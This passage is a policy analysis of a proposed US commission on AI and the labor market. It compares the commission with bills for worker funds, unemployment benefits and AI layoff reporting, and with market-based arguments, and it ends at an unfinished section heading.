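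Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies AI and the labor market, wants productivity gains to become "broad-based economic opportunity". Ruth Whittaker of Third Way, a center-left think tank, says the country cannot rely on the industry to make that happen. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation hopes for a "competitive advantage" for American workers and businesses, and Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project treats reskilling as part of a struggle between nations. Rounds is closest to these last two. He wants to keep America "ahead of our global competitors", although his statement does not name China.

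Several endorsers have more practical requests. Anne Kress, who runs Northern Virginia Community College, needs to know more about future careers to plan courses. The Partnership for Public Service asks lawmakers to look at AI's effect on federal employees. The Society for Human Resource Management, which represents personnel managers, considers employers' views essential.

All of these people can support better training. Taxes and benefits would be much more likely to divide them, and their statements barely mention either. Brynjolfsson is the only endorser whose statement mentions taxation, and none mentions unemployment insurance, though the final report must cover both. For example, the commission could propose a levy on AI companies to top up the pay of displaced workers who took lower-paid jobs. A supporter who wanted the gains shared could welcome the levy, while one who cared most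 about competitiveness could oppose it. The long list of endorsers is good evidence that many organizations want the discussion, but very little evidence that they would support the outcome.

### The missing unions

The unions missing from the endorser list do not appear to have taken a public position on the bill since its launch. Their silence does not show that they oppose it, because they may have had other priorities or the sponsors may not have asked them.

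In spring 2026 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, joined 39 other organizations in a letter telling Congress that workers "cannot afford to wait". The letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute as *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*, praises bills on workplace surveillance, civil rights and labor market data but does not mention the Warner–Rounds commission. It does urge House Democrats' new commission on AI to listen to members who know about labor protections, so the signatories evidently think some commissions can be useful.

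Two union presidents, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters, have since endorsed a different bill, Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would charge the industry for programs to help workers. In the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), both praise it for giving workers a place "at the table". Warner's own transition fund would give labor representatives a third of its board seats. The commission bill reserves no seat for labor, and adding a similar provision would be an obvious way to seek union support, though the bill might lose some support elsewhere.

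### Does a study suit the companies?

A company that expects Congress to tax it or make it pay for retraining gains from every year Congress only studies the question. Five large technology companies endorsed the proposed commission. Kovac (2026) concludes in *Every Commission Studying AI Job Loss Is Funded by the Companies* that a commission with such backers will not recommend levies on AI-driven displacement. The Congressional Research Service describes a related criticism, that legislators create commissions for "blame avoidance".

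Kovac's conclusion goes too far. Endorsing a bill gives a company no vote on the commission, and the law would require recommendations on taxation regardless of the companies' wishes. Kovac also does not show that the companies asked for a delay. They could support the bill for other reasons, such as wanting better-trained customers or a predictable national policy. ARI endorsed the commission and also signed the letter calling for urgent legislation, so at least one group that wants binding rules sees no conflict between them.

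Warner's own record is the best reply to the charge of delay. He introduced the layoff-reporting bill four months before the commission bill, and the transition fund four months after it. The fund would raise taxes on data center owners without waiting for any report, and nothing in S. 4046 would stop Congress from passing it first. Warner also does not present the commission as a sufficient response. In the interview with Big Technology, he called the commission and the layoff-reporting bill "small incremental steps".

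The July announcement lists only two supporters for the fund, Jyotishi and Veronica Goodman of the Center for American Progress. It lists no companies, but it also lists no unions, even though unions would gain seats on the fund's board. The list is probably just short, so the companies' absence doesn't show that they support a study and oppose a bill that costs them money.

Warner's record is convincing evidence that he does not want to postpone action, but it does not show what his colleagues would do. Warner told Big Technology that members of Congress who find a subject too complicated "want to try to punt on that", and a sitting commission would give them a respectable reason to wait until 2028. The sponsors could reduce that risk by putting the commission in the same bill as a measure that takes effect immediately, such as layoff reporting. That bill would be harder to pass, because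 companies that are happy to endorse a study may not want to report their layoffs.

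## The case for legislating now

Some Democrats do not want to wait until 2028. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, 2026, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon followed a month later with a bill to expand unemployment benefits. Several research groups and many economists also want preparations to start before anyone knows how many jobs AI will displace.

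### Kelly's bill and Wyden's

Senator Mark Kelly's bill would set up a federal trust fund for "workers, jobseekers, and communities", according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). He had proposed the AI Horizon Fund, as it is called, in a policy roadmap a year earlier. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that Congress would start the fund with $30 billion. That is more than 5,700 times the budget of the Warner–Rounds commission. The fund would repay the Treasury over time from new taxes on the largest technology companies. Kelly's office did not immediately say how much those taxes would raise, so the fund's size beyond the first $30 billion is unclear.

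The money would support training, small businesses and people starting businesses. It would also pay for "service-to-career" jobs, which combine paid work with a route into an occupation. For example, someone might earn a wage as a nursing home aide while working toward a care certificate. According to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly, Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, likes this part of the bill because it would give experience to entry-level workers whom AI is displacing. The bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks.

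The grants for paid work in Kelly's bill would go to jobs that rely on "human judgment, trust, physical presence, communication, and relationship-based work". This choice assumes that AI will not replace people in those jobs. That may well be right where the work requires physical presence, since a chatbot cannot do tasks such as lifting a patient. It is less certain for judgment and communication, because AI systems already do a good deal of both. So the bill still depends partly on predicting how AI will affect jobs, which is what the commission is supposed to study.

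Unions have supported this bill much more strongly than the commission. The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers back it, as do two Arizona locals, one from the Teamsters and one from the United Food and Commercial Workers. Karla Schumann of Teamsters Local 104 singles out the bill's support for apprenticeships. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, also supports the bill and says the companies bringing in AI "should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause". The bill had no cosponsors when Kelly introduced it.

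Two days before that, Kelly told the Senate that when the master alarm is flashing, "You don't form a committee." The speech, as quoted in Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech* (2026), attacked President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, and the line came just after Kelly complained that Johnson wanted "a summit someday". Kelly did not mention the Warner–Rounds commission bill in the quoted passages.

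Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act is narrower. It would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which now vary widely between states, and cover more kinds of workers. In *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, Blake (2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26. Democrats Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren cosponsored the bill. Wyden wants the system updated "before the next economic crisis", whether or not AI causes it.

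### What the economists asked for

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it. Within two days it had almost 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and include former officials such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. Senior people at AI companies also signed, including OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

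The four-sentence statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that it could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and much faster, and that the risks include large-scale job displacement. It says economists, policymakers and technology leaders should act now "to understand the economics of transformative AI" and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward complementing people.

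*We Must Act Now* (2026) supports immediate legislation less strongly than its title suggests. The signatories do not endorse a bill, a benefit or a tax, and Wilson (2026), in *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*, notes that they make no specific legislative proposals. Their advice starts with understanding, which is the purpose of a commission. Cunningham, one of the organizers, compares the present to "driving in the fog" and calls for a coordinated effort to bring clarity, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now*. Someone could consistently sign the statement and support S. 4046, as Brynjolfsson has done.

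Still, most of the organizers want more than research. Agrawal says "we cannot afford to wait for the full transformation to arrive". Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, says "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". This is a fair criticism of steering the technology, which requires some idea of how it will develop, but a weaker objection to paying people who have lost their jobs.

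### Why act before the effects are known?

The basic argument for legislating now is that it works like insurance. A family insures its house without predicting a fire, because the loss would be ruinous and it can't buy a policy once the house is burning. By the same reasoning, uncertainty about AI is a reason to prepare, whereas the commission's supporters treat it as a reason to study. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by the Brookings Institution, works out the costs of one scheme to protect workers from AI-driven disruption.

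The insurance comparison suits some programs much better than others. Wyden's longer benefits are close to real insurance because the extra weeks would cost little while unemployment stayed low and a lot if it reached 8.5%. But with a training grant, the government pays for the course whether or not AI takes anyone's job. If the feared displacement never came, much of Kelly's $30 billion could still do some good, but supporters would have to justify it as ordinary spending on training.

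Programs also take time to build. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who supports Kelly's bill, says that when he was building internet platforms he watched policy "arrive years after the consequences did". Jacob Leibenluft drew a similar lesson from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lost their jobs to imports, in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Help has to match the scale of the disruption, arrive fast and leave workers free to make their own choices, according to the summary of his lessons in the Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets*.

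If Congress passed a training law at the end of June 2027, officials took a year to write rules and award grants, and the courses lasted two years, the first graduates would finish in mid-2030. If Congress waited for the commission and passed the same law at the end of 2028, they would finish at the end of 2031, eighteen months later.

But the case for speed is weaker for job training. A course that Congress pays for in 2027 has to lead to a job that exists in 2030, and the faster AI improves, the harder it is to choose such a course. A laid-off paralegal can use cash benefits whatever the next job turns out to be. People who expect very rapid change therefore have more reason to begin with benefits than with training for particular occupations.

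The third argument is that many remedies are worth having whatever effect AI has. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues this for a stronger safety net, and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) makes a similar argument for its five proposals.

This seems right but incomplete, and it is the best answer to the worry about guessing wrong. But if better unemployment benefits were a good idea all along, uncertainty about AI doesn't explain why Congress hasn't passed them. The two parties have long disagreed about how generous benefits should be and who should pay. A report on AI would not settle that disagreement, and stressing the urgency of AI may not either.

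### What thirteen months means for AI

The commission would have thirteen months to finish its work, and AI could change a great deal in that time. The best available measure is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer and harder tasks.

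If the length of software tasks that AI can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 3.6 times in the thirteen months between the bill becoming law and the final report. AI could then do software tasks about twelve times as long. The table starts from 27 hours, and its last row assumes that the president signs the bill on March 1, 2027.

| Months after enactment | Event | Doublings | Growth in task length | Task length, starting from 27 hours |
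|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Interim report | 1.9 | about 4 times | about 100 hours |
| 13 | Final report | 3.6 | about 12 times | about 330 hours |
| 22 | End of the 120th Congress | 6.1 | about 69 times | about 1,900 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 330 hours is about eight weeks of work and 1,900 hours is most of a working year. The commission's first hearings would be about systems that could do a few days' work, but by the time Congress voted on the results, systems might be able to do nearly a year's work.

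These figures are extrapolations and should not carry too much weight. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025. A rise from there to 27 hours in twenty months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, although the newer tasks are not strictly comparable with the old ones. At that pace, the time horizon would grow roughly eightfold or ninefold in thirteen months. Growth could also slow for unforeseen reasons. A more basic limitation is that the measure covers mostly software, and a 50% success rate is too low for most employers.

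### Capability and adoption

Jobs change only when employers adopt AI, so a twelvefold rise in task length would not mean twelve times as many lost jobs. Adoption takes more than a capable model. If a model could handle an insurer's routine claims tomorrow, the insurer would still have to connect it to old records, decide who answers for its mistakes, satisfy regulators and reorganize the claims department. A better model might shorten some of these steps by needing less supervision, but not all of them.

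Adoption looks much slower. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and use at work is rising gradually. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's 27-hour figure comes from checkable tasks, so it may overstate what AI can do in a typical office.

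This is a good reply to the claim that waiting thirteen months would be fatal, but it does not show that waiting is safe for everyone. More than 60% of firms in computing and publishing already use AI, so a programmer may be affected years before a plumber is. The Census share also counts a firm whose staff use a chatbot to tidy up emails the same as one that has automated its customer service.

Slow adoption would give Congress more time to build programs as well as to study AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

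### Does Congress have to choose?

Congress could legally create the commission and pass Kelly's or Wyden's bill in the same week. Kelly's bill would create its own expert council, with members from labor, higher education and workforce development, to oversee the fund. The council could use the commission's findings to decide what to pay for.

Some people already support both approaches. Warner backs both the commission and his own transition fund, as does Shalin Jyotishi of New America. Third Way endorsed the commission in March. Two months later, Third Way's Horwitz and Moller (2026) set out in *AI Disruption Plan* how to prepare Americans for a "labor shock", though they called the effect on jobs "far less clear" than the coming transformation of the economy.

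It would make sense for Congress to pass minimum standards for unemployment benefits now, along with automatic extensions when unemployment rises, and leave AI taxes and large training programs for the commission to study. Kelly's bill contains both kinds of measure, so Congress could pass its benefit provisions and start its paid-work grants as a small trial.

The harder problem is finding the votes to pass a bill. Kelly's and Wyden's bills will lapse in January along with S. 4046, and neither had a Republican cosponsor when introduced. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders would have the government take a 50% stake in large AI companies, and Roll Call found no single Democratic plan on the economic effects of AI. Wyden is in line to chair the Finance Committee as its senior Democrat, so better benefits should at least get a hearing. Congress can pass some tax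 and spending measures with a simple majority in the Senate, but President Trump could still veto them. If Democrats spent 2027 on a bill that Trump would not sign, workers would wait as long as they would for the commission, and Congress would have no report at the end.

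## The case for better data first, and the case for leaving adjustment to markets

Kelly and Wyden want Congress to act on what it already knows, but another group of bills is based on the view that Congress needs better data more than recommendations. A commission starting work in 2027 would have to estimate AI's effect on jobs from statistics that agencies mostly designed before people used chatbots at work. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, complained at a July 2026 hearing that these statistics "too often fail to tell us how occupations' tasks are changing", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

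The disagreement is mostly about whether better data or the commission should come first, and few people present one as an alternative to the other. Warner sponsors bills for both, and he has urged the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to publish more on AI and work, according to an April statement from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

### Asking employers to count

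The most direct way to find out how many people AI puts out of work is to ask their employers. Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act for this purpose in November 2025. Warner wanted "a clear picture of AI's impact on the workforce", according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Hawley cited projections that AI could drive unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Sara Jacobs, who co-leads the House commission bill, joined a Democrat and a Republican to introduce a House version in June 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026).

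Under the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), each covered employer would send the Labor Department four numbers every quarter:

- people it laid off because AI had taken over their work;
- people it hired because of AI;
- recently occupied positions it had decided not to fill because of AI;
- people it was retraining because of AI.

In each case the effect must be "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill does not define. The department would publish the totals within 60 days of the end of the quarter.

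The bill covers federal agencies and every publicly traded company, regardless of size, although its sponsors say it applies to "major companies". Private companies would report only if the Labor Department wrote regulations to include them. A listed biotech firm with 30 employees would report from the start, while a private employer of 50,000 would not report until regulations covered it.

Employers would also have to report their industry, but not the occupations of the people they laid off. The figures could show that insurers cut 4,000 jobs because of AI without showing whether those jobs belonged to claims adjusters or programmers, which a college would want to know when planning its courses. The department could require employers to report occupations, since the bill lets it require other information.

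### A company that stops hiring

Suppose ten of a software company's 500 programmers leave, and the company decides that its AI tools make it unnecessary to replace them. The Clarity Act would require the company to report those ten jobs, because people held them in the previous quarter. But suppose the company's sales are also growing, and it hires none of the 100 additional programmers it would once have needed to keep up. It would not have to report those 100 jobs, because nobody ever held them. It also would not have to report a job that it left vacant for six months before deciding not to fill it.

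This gap is serious because AI may reduce hiring before it causes many layoffs. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, told the July hearing that the data on young workers in the fields most exposed to AI suggests slower hiring more than layoffs. She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out.

### A company that blames AI for other cuts

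An executive whose sales are falling may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient, but leave AI out of a government report to avoid bad publicity. Because a company can have both motives at once, its reports could overstate or understate AI's role. Kertai (2025), in *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion*, warns that companies may also adopt less AI, or adopt it later, to avoid appearing on a public list of AI layoffs. The Clarity Act contains no penalty for a wrong report, and proving a report false would be hard because only the company knows what it would have done without AI.

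Even an honest company may have no single correct figure for how many layoffs AI caused. Suppose an insurer lays off 200 people after losing customers and installing an AI claims system. Its managers believe the lost customers alone would have led to 120 layoffs, and the AI system alone to 100. They could attribute 100 layoffs (50%) to AI, because it would have caused that many by itself, or 80 (40%), because it added that many to the 120 from lost business. GovAI treats the reliability of such attributions as a key open question about the current bills.

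New York has tried a simple version of the idea. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers that file mass-layoff notices to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) names Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the filers.

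New York's count of zero is hard to believe, because the box covers every kind of automation and companies were automating work long before AI. AI may have caused few mass layoffs there, but it seems likely that some employers left the box blank because ticking it could only bring them trouble. A federal version with the same incentives might also produce zeros, which would be worse than no data if legislators took them as proof that automation was causing no layoffs.

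### The Great American AI Act draft

Representative Obernolte, who leads the House commission bill, has also backed a much broader effort to collect data. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, includes a long title on the workforce along with rules for AI developers.

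Much of that title resembles the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Banks introduced in December 2025 and which he and John Hickenlooper promoted at the July hearing. Two more Republicans and another Democrat cosponsor the act. The draft also repeats the wording of a $7 million prize competition for measuring which tasks AI can automate. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) quoted that wording from what appears to be the PREPARE Act.

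The draft would first require the Labor Department to hold a workshop, within 180 days, to discuss what is worth measuring. The department would invite economists, AI experts, labor representatives and others, and would have to include people who disagree about how far and how fast AI will affect the demand for labor. Participants would criticize the Bureau of Labor Statistics' assumptions and try to rank proposals by the value of the information each would produce. The department would then name at least five datasets or analyses that it could produce within two years. This is a sensible way to begin, and S. 4046 has no similar process.

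Within a year, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would add or improve AI questions in five surveys, including the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. The questions would cover what type of AI people use, how intensively they use it, which occupations or tasks it affects most, and whether it changes the time or quality of their work. The answers could distinguish light from heavy AI use, which the current count of firms using AI does not.

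The Census Bureau would also track how workers move between occupations, covering at least 15 that AI may affect. If claims adjusters were losing their jobs, for example, the figures could show whether they were becoming underwriters or warehouse workers. The bureau could run small pilots with states that add job titles to the wage records employers already file. Palagashvili asked for something similar at the hearing. Job titles would also help with the company that stops hiring, because its records would show that its number of programmers was staying flat, without the company having to explain why.

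She also suggested linking companies' survey answers about AI to their later hiring and wages, so that researchers could compare insurers that adopted AI with similar insurers that did not. The two groups might differ in other ways, since growing companies may adopt AI sooner. Economists have methods for dealing with that problem, but no good method for checking an employer's guess that AI caused 40% of a layoff.

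AI companies could choose to share data on the use of AI at work in confidence. The Labor Department could not use the data for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. The draft would require the department to correct for the bias in who volunteers, which would be difficult if the companies with the most worrying figures stayed out. The commission in S. 4046, by contrast, could subpoena those companies.

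A new AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department would analyze the results and plan for several levels of AI impact. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a hub of this name in July 2025, so the idea has support in the administration as well as in both parties in Congress. The hub would get no new money. The department could pay for it from funds for training programs or research, so some of the money might come from programs that help workers. The draft's data sections would authorize $25 million in total through 2030, including $6 million to hire up to 20 experts at a time. Congress would still have to appropriate that money, whereas S. 4046 directly appropriates the commission's $5.25 million.

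### Layoff notices with a percentage

The draft has its own layoff reporting provision, which would add information about AI to notices that federal law already requires. Employers with 100 or more workers must give 60 days' notice of layoffs that affect at least 50 people at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the notice would also have to describe the AI system and its use, estimate the percentage of job losses due to it, and list any steps the employer took to retrain people. The Labor Department would write guidance on the estimate, and an employer that made one in good faith would be in compliance.

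This improves on New York's checkbox, but it would still miss companies that stop hiring and many large layoffs. The notice law generally defines a mass layoff as one that affects at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the site's staff, or at least 500 people. A bank that dismissed 300 of the 2,000 people at its headquarters, a few from each department, would not have to give notice.

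A worse flaw in the wording is that the draft's AI clause mentions only "mass layoffs". The notice law treats a "plant closing", which includes shutting an operating unit within a site, as a separate category. Read literally, the clause would let a company that replaced an entire call center with chatbots give notice of the closure without mentioning AI. The drafters almost certainly did not mean to leave out the clearest cases of displacement, and adding "or plant closing" to the clause would fix the problem.

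### Studies of what to do next

The draft would also start some policy work now by having the Labor Department study a possible Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program, drawing on the program for workers who lost jobs to imports. The department would examine how much evidence a worker should need, whether individuals or groups should apply, and whether it could give preliminary approval and check the details afterwards. It would also consider pilots that assign help at random to test whether it works.

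The hardest question for such a program is who qualifies. Workers would have to show that AI caused their job loss to receive benefits, so the attribution problem would become a dispute over money. A laid-off adjuster at the insurer described above might qualify or not depending on how the managers made their calculations. Paying everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, would avoid the problem but cost more.

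The hub would also publish a report within 18 months on policy options, covering unemployment insurance, tax provisions for displaced workers, portable benefits that follow a worker between jobs, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The commission in S. 4046 would have to cover several of the same subjects and recommend laws, while the hub would only set out a range of options.

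If Congress passed both measures on the same day, most of the new evidence would arrive after the commission had finished its report.

| Months after enactment | Latest deadline | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Workshop on what to measure | Draft |
| 7 | Job and revenue estimates | Commission |
| 12 | New survey questions and AI layoff notices | Draft |
| 13 | Recommended laws | Commission |
| 18 | First figures on moves between occupations, and options report | Draft |
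| 24 | Study of adjustment assistance | Draft |

The timetable is the best argument for collecting data first. The commission would write its recommendations about a month after the agencies revised their surveys, when there would be few responses to analyze. But the timetable is a weak argument for doing nothing else until 2029, because the case for prompt unemployment benefits depends much less on new data than the choice of training programs does. Congress could pass the survey provisions early in 2027 and give the commission a later deadline, since the provisions cost little and divide the parties less than taxes do.

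In July 2026, the draft's oversight rules for frontier developers became a stand-alone House bill, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It is not known whether anyone will introduce the workforce title separately.

### The case for leaving adjustment to markets

Some analysts doubt that Congress needs a new program, because they expect AI to follow the usual course of new technology. Suppose AI lets a law firm review contracts for a third of the old price. Some clients who could never afford a lawyer now hire one, and others spend the savings elsewhere, which creates work in other businesses. Workers move to the employers that are hiring, and no official has to predict which ones those will be. A tax or rule that discourages the firm from using AI would protect some of its current jobs, but clients would pay more and the new jobs would not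 appear.

Much of this case comes from Kertai, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation. Kertai argues that people predicted factories without workers when industrial robots arrived and the end of trucking when self-driving trucks did, yet most new technologies have created more specialized and better-paid work instead of mass layoffs. Companies that don't adopt new technology can also lose out to competitors and cut jobs. On this view, a policy that frightens companies away from AI would slow growth and limit wage gains. Kertai still wants the government to measure AI adoption better and pay for hands-on retraining.

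The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says existing data indicates that AI is enhancing the American workforce, not replacing it. In its review of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, Cato contrasts the draft's focus on retraining and guidance with proposals for heavy subsidies or for "micromanaging businesses' staffing decisions through tax policy". Although Cato opposes federal intervention and warns that government-funded research can be wasteful and politically slanted, it approves of updating how the government collects economic data.

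Will Rinehart, in testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, called generative AI a "skill equalizer" because studies consistently find that it especially raises the productivity of lower-skilled workers. If so, slowing adoption would hold back some of the people Congress wants to protect. Rinehart also noted falling employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, but suggested that AI had made job searches harder for applicants with little experience. In that case, employers might need better ways to judge beginners, which a program for displaced workers would not provide.

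Vice President JD Vance made a similar case at a Paris summit in February 2025, more than a year before the commission bill. He said that AI would make workers more productive rather than replace them, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. None of these advocates appears to have addressed the bill. Kertai wrote before its introduction, and Cato's review does not mention it. Kertai's institute is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which endorsed the commission, so a critic of layoff reports may still support a study.

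Someone who favors leaving adjustment to markets would still have one good reason to object to S. 4046. The bill requires the commission's final report to include legislative recommendations on all five of its subjects, including taxation and unemployment insurance. A commission that concluded Congress should leave some of them alone would have no obvious way to say so. The inquiry would be more open if the commission could recommend no change, or the repeal of existing rules that make it hard to switch occupations.

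The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Forecasts about self-driving trucks failed largely because the trucks took much longer to develop than people expected, so their failure is weak evidence about what happens when a technology works. Past machines also left plenty of tasks that only people could do, and the market mechanism depends on such tasks. If AI could also do most of the new work created by cheaper contracts, demand could grow without creating many jobs for people. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but the record of earlier technologies doesn't rule it out.

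### When the economy recovers but the worker does not

The strongest reply to the case for leaving adjustment to markets is that, even if overall employment recovers, the people who get the new jobs are often not the people who lost the old ones.

James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found both effects in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), a study of American telephone operators. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the country's telephone network. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women. Later groups of young women were no less likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work grew. But women who were already operators when the switches arrived were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

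Studies of mass layoffs show how large such losses can be. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, found that years after leaving struggling firms, long-serving Pennsylvania workers were still earning about 25% less than they would have otherwise. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, estimated how much men with several years in their jobs lost over the two decades after a mass layoff. They lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of previous earnings if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone earning $60,000, those losses are about $84,000 and $168,000 respectively.

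These figures may overstate how much AI will hurt a typical worker. They cover people with long service, who tend to have more to lose, and mass layoffs are more sudden than most automation. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2025), James Bessen and colleagues studied Dutch companies and found that existing employees at those that automated lost on average only about a tenth of one year's earnings over five years. But that average includes the many people who kept their jobs. Older and longer-serving workers lost more, and public benefits replaced only part of the lost earnings.

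This evidence is a good reason to help displaced workers, but not to slow the adoption of AI. The telephone operators would have been better off with some of the savings from automatic switching, and AT&T could still have installed the switches. The market case is therefore much stronger against staffing rules than against benefits for displaced workers. Its advocates could accept more generous benefits without giving up their main argument, although they would still want to know who would pay and whether the benefits would keep people out of work longer.

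## Can AI's effect on jobs be forecast industry by industry?

How much help displaced workers will need depends on how many there are and which employers they worked for. The U.S. Senate bill would require the commission to address this first, in an interim report estimating AI's effect on employment five and ten years ahead for every industry with a six-digit NAICS code.

The 2022 edition of NAICS has 1,012 industries at that level, according to Chmura's *What are NAICS codes and how industries use them for workforce decisions*, so the report would need 2,024 estimates. The commission would have about five months between its first meeting and the deadline, so it would have to produce 13 estimates a day, weekends included. Many of the industries are very narrow. Gold mining and silver mining had separate codes until the 2022 revision merged them (Census Bureau, 2024).

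The list also keeps changing. The 2017 edition had 1,057 codes, and the 2022 revision affected more than 100 of them. The Census Bureau plans to move most of its economic surveys to the 2022 codes by the end of 2027, but its *NAICS Update Process Fact Sheet* tentatively scheduled a newer edition for January 2027. *Take Action*, a campaign page from the women's business group USWCC, counts 46 industries that the government proposes to merge in that edition. A commission reporting in October 2027 might have data coded under two editions and be expected to use a third, because S. 4046 does not specify which to use. Statisticians can convert between editions, but the work would take time that the commission doesn't have.

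### How to build an estimate

AI changes how people do particular tasks, while NAICS classifies the businesses that employ them. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the effects on businesses from the effects on tasks, making an assumption at every step.

Forecasts usually start with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. One common measure, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, counts a task in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, combines what AI could do with what people use it for. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use, so a forecaster could put them near the top or the bottom of the list, depending on the measure.

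Forecasters also have to combine exposure with the speed of adoption, which is hard to measure even for the present. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford review co-written by a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compares the Census Bureau's figure for firms with much higher figures from other surveys. A household survey finds that over 40% of workers use AI, and a survey of executives puts the figure at over 80% of employees. The surveys measure different things, and a forecaster has to choose one measure before guessing its level in 2032.

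The forecast must also allow for the two effects that advocates of market adjustment rely on: extra demand for cheaper services and new kinds of work. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers about the new tasks created by chatbots. About 35% of these tasks involved reviewing AI output and checking compliance, and 26% involved fitting AI into how a workplace runs. Nobody knows how much of this work will remain once the systems need less checking.

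The last step uses a matrix that gives each occupation's share of each industry's workforce. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used one to turn occupations' exposure scores into industry scores, weighting each occupation by its share of the workforce. The official SOC list has 867 detailed occupations, so a full matrix for 1,012 industries would have about 877,000 cells, most of them empty. Meng and Chen stopped at four-digit industries, the level at which hiring and employment are reported in the government records they used. At six digits, the commission would often have to assume that a narrow industry has the same mix of occupations as the broader group it belongs to.

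### An example: customer service staff

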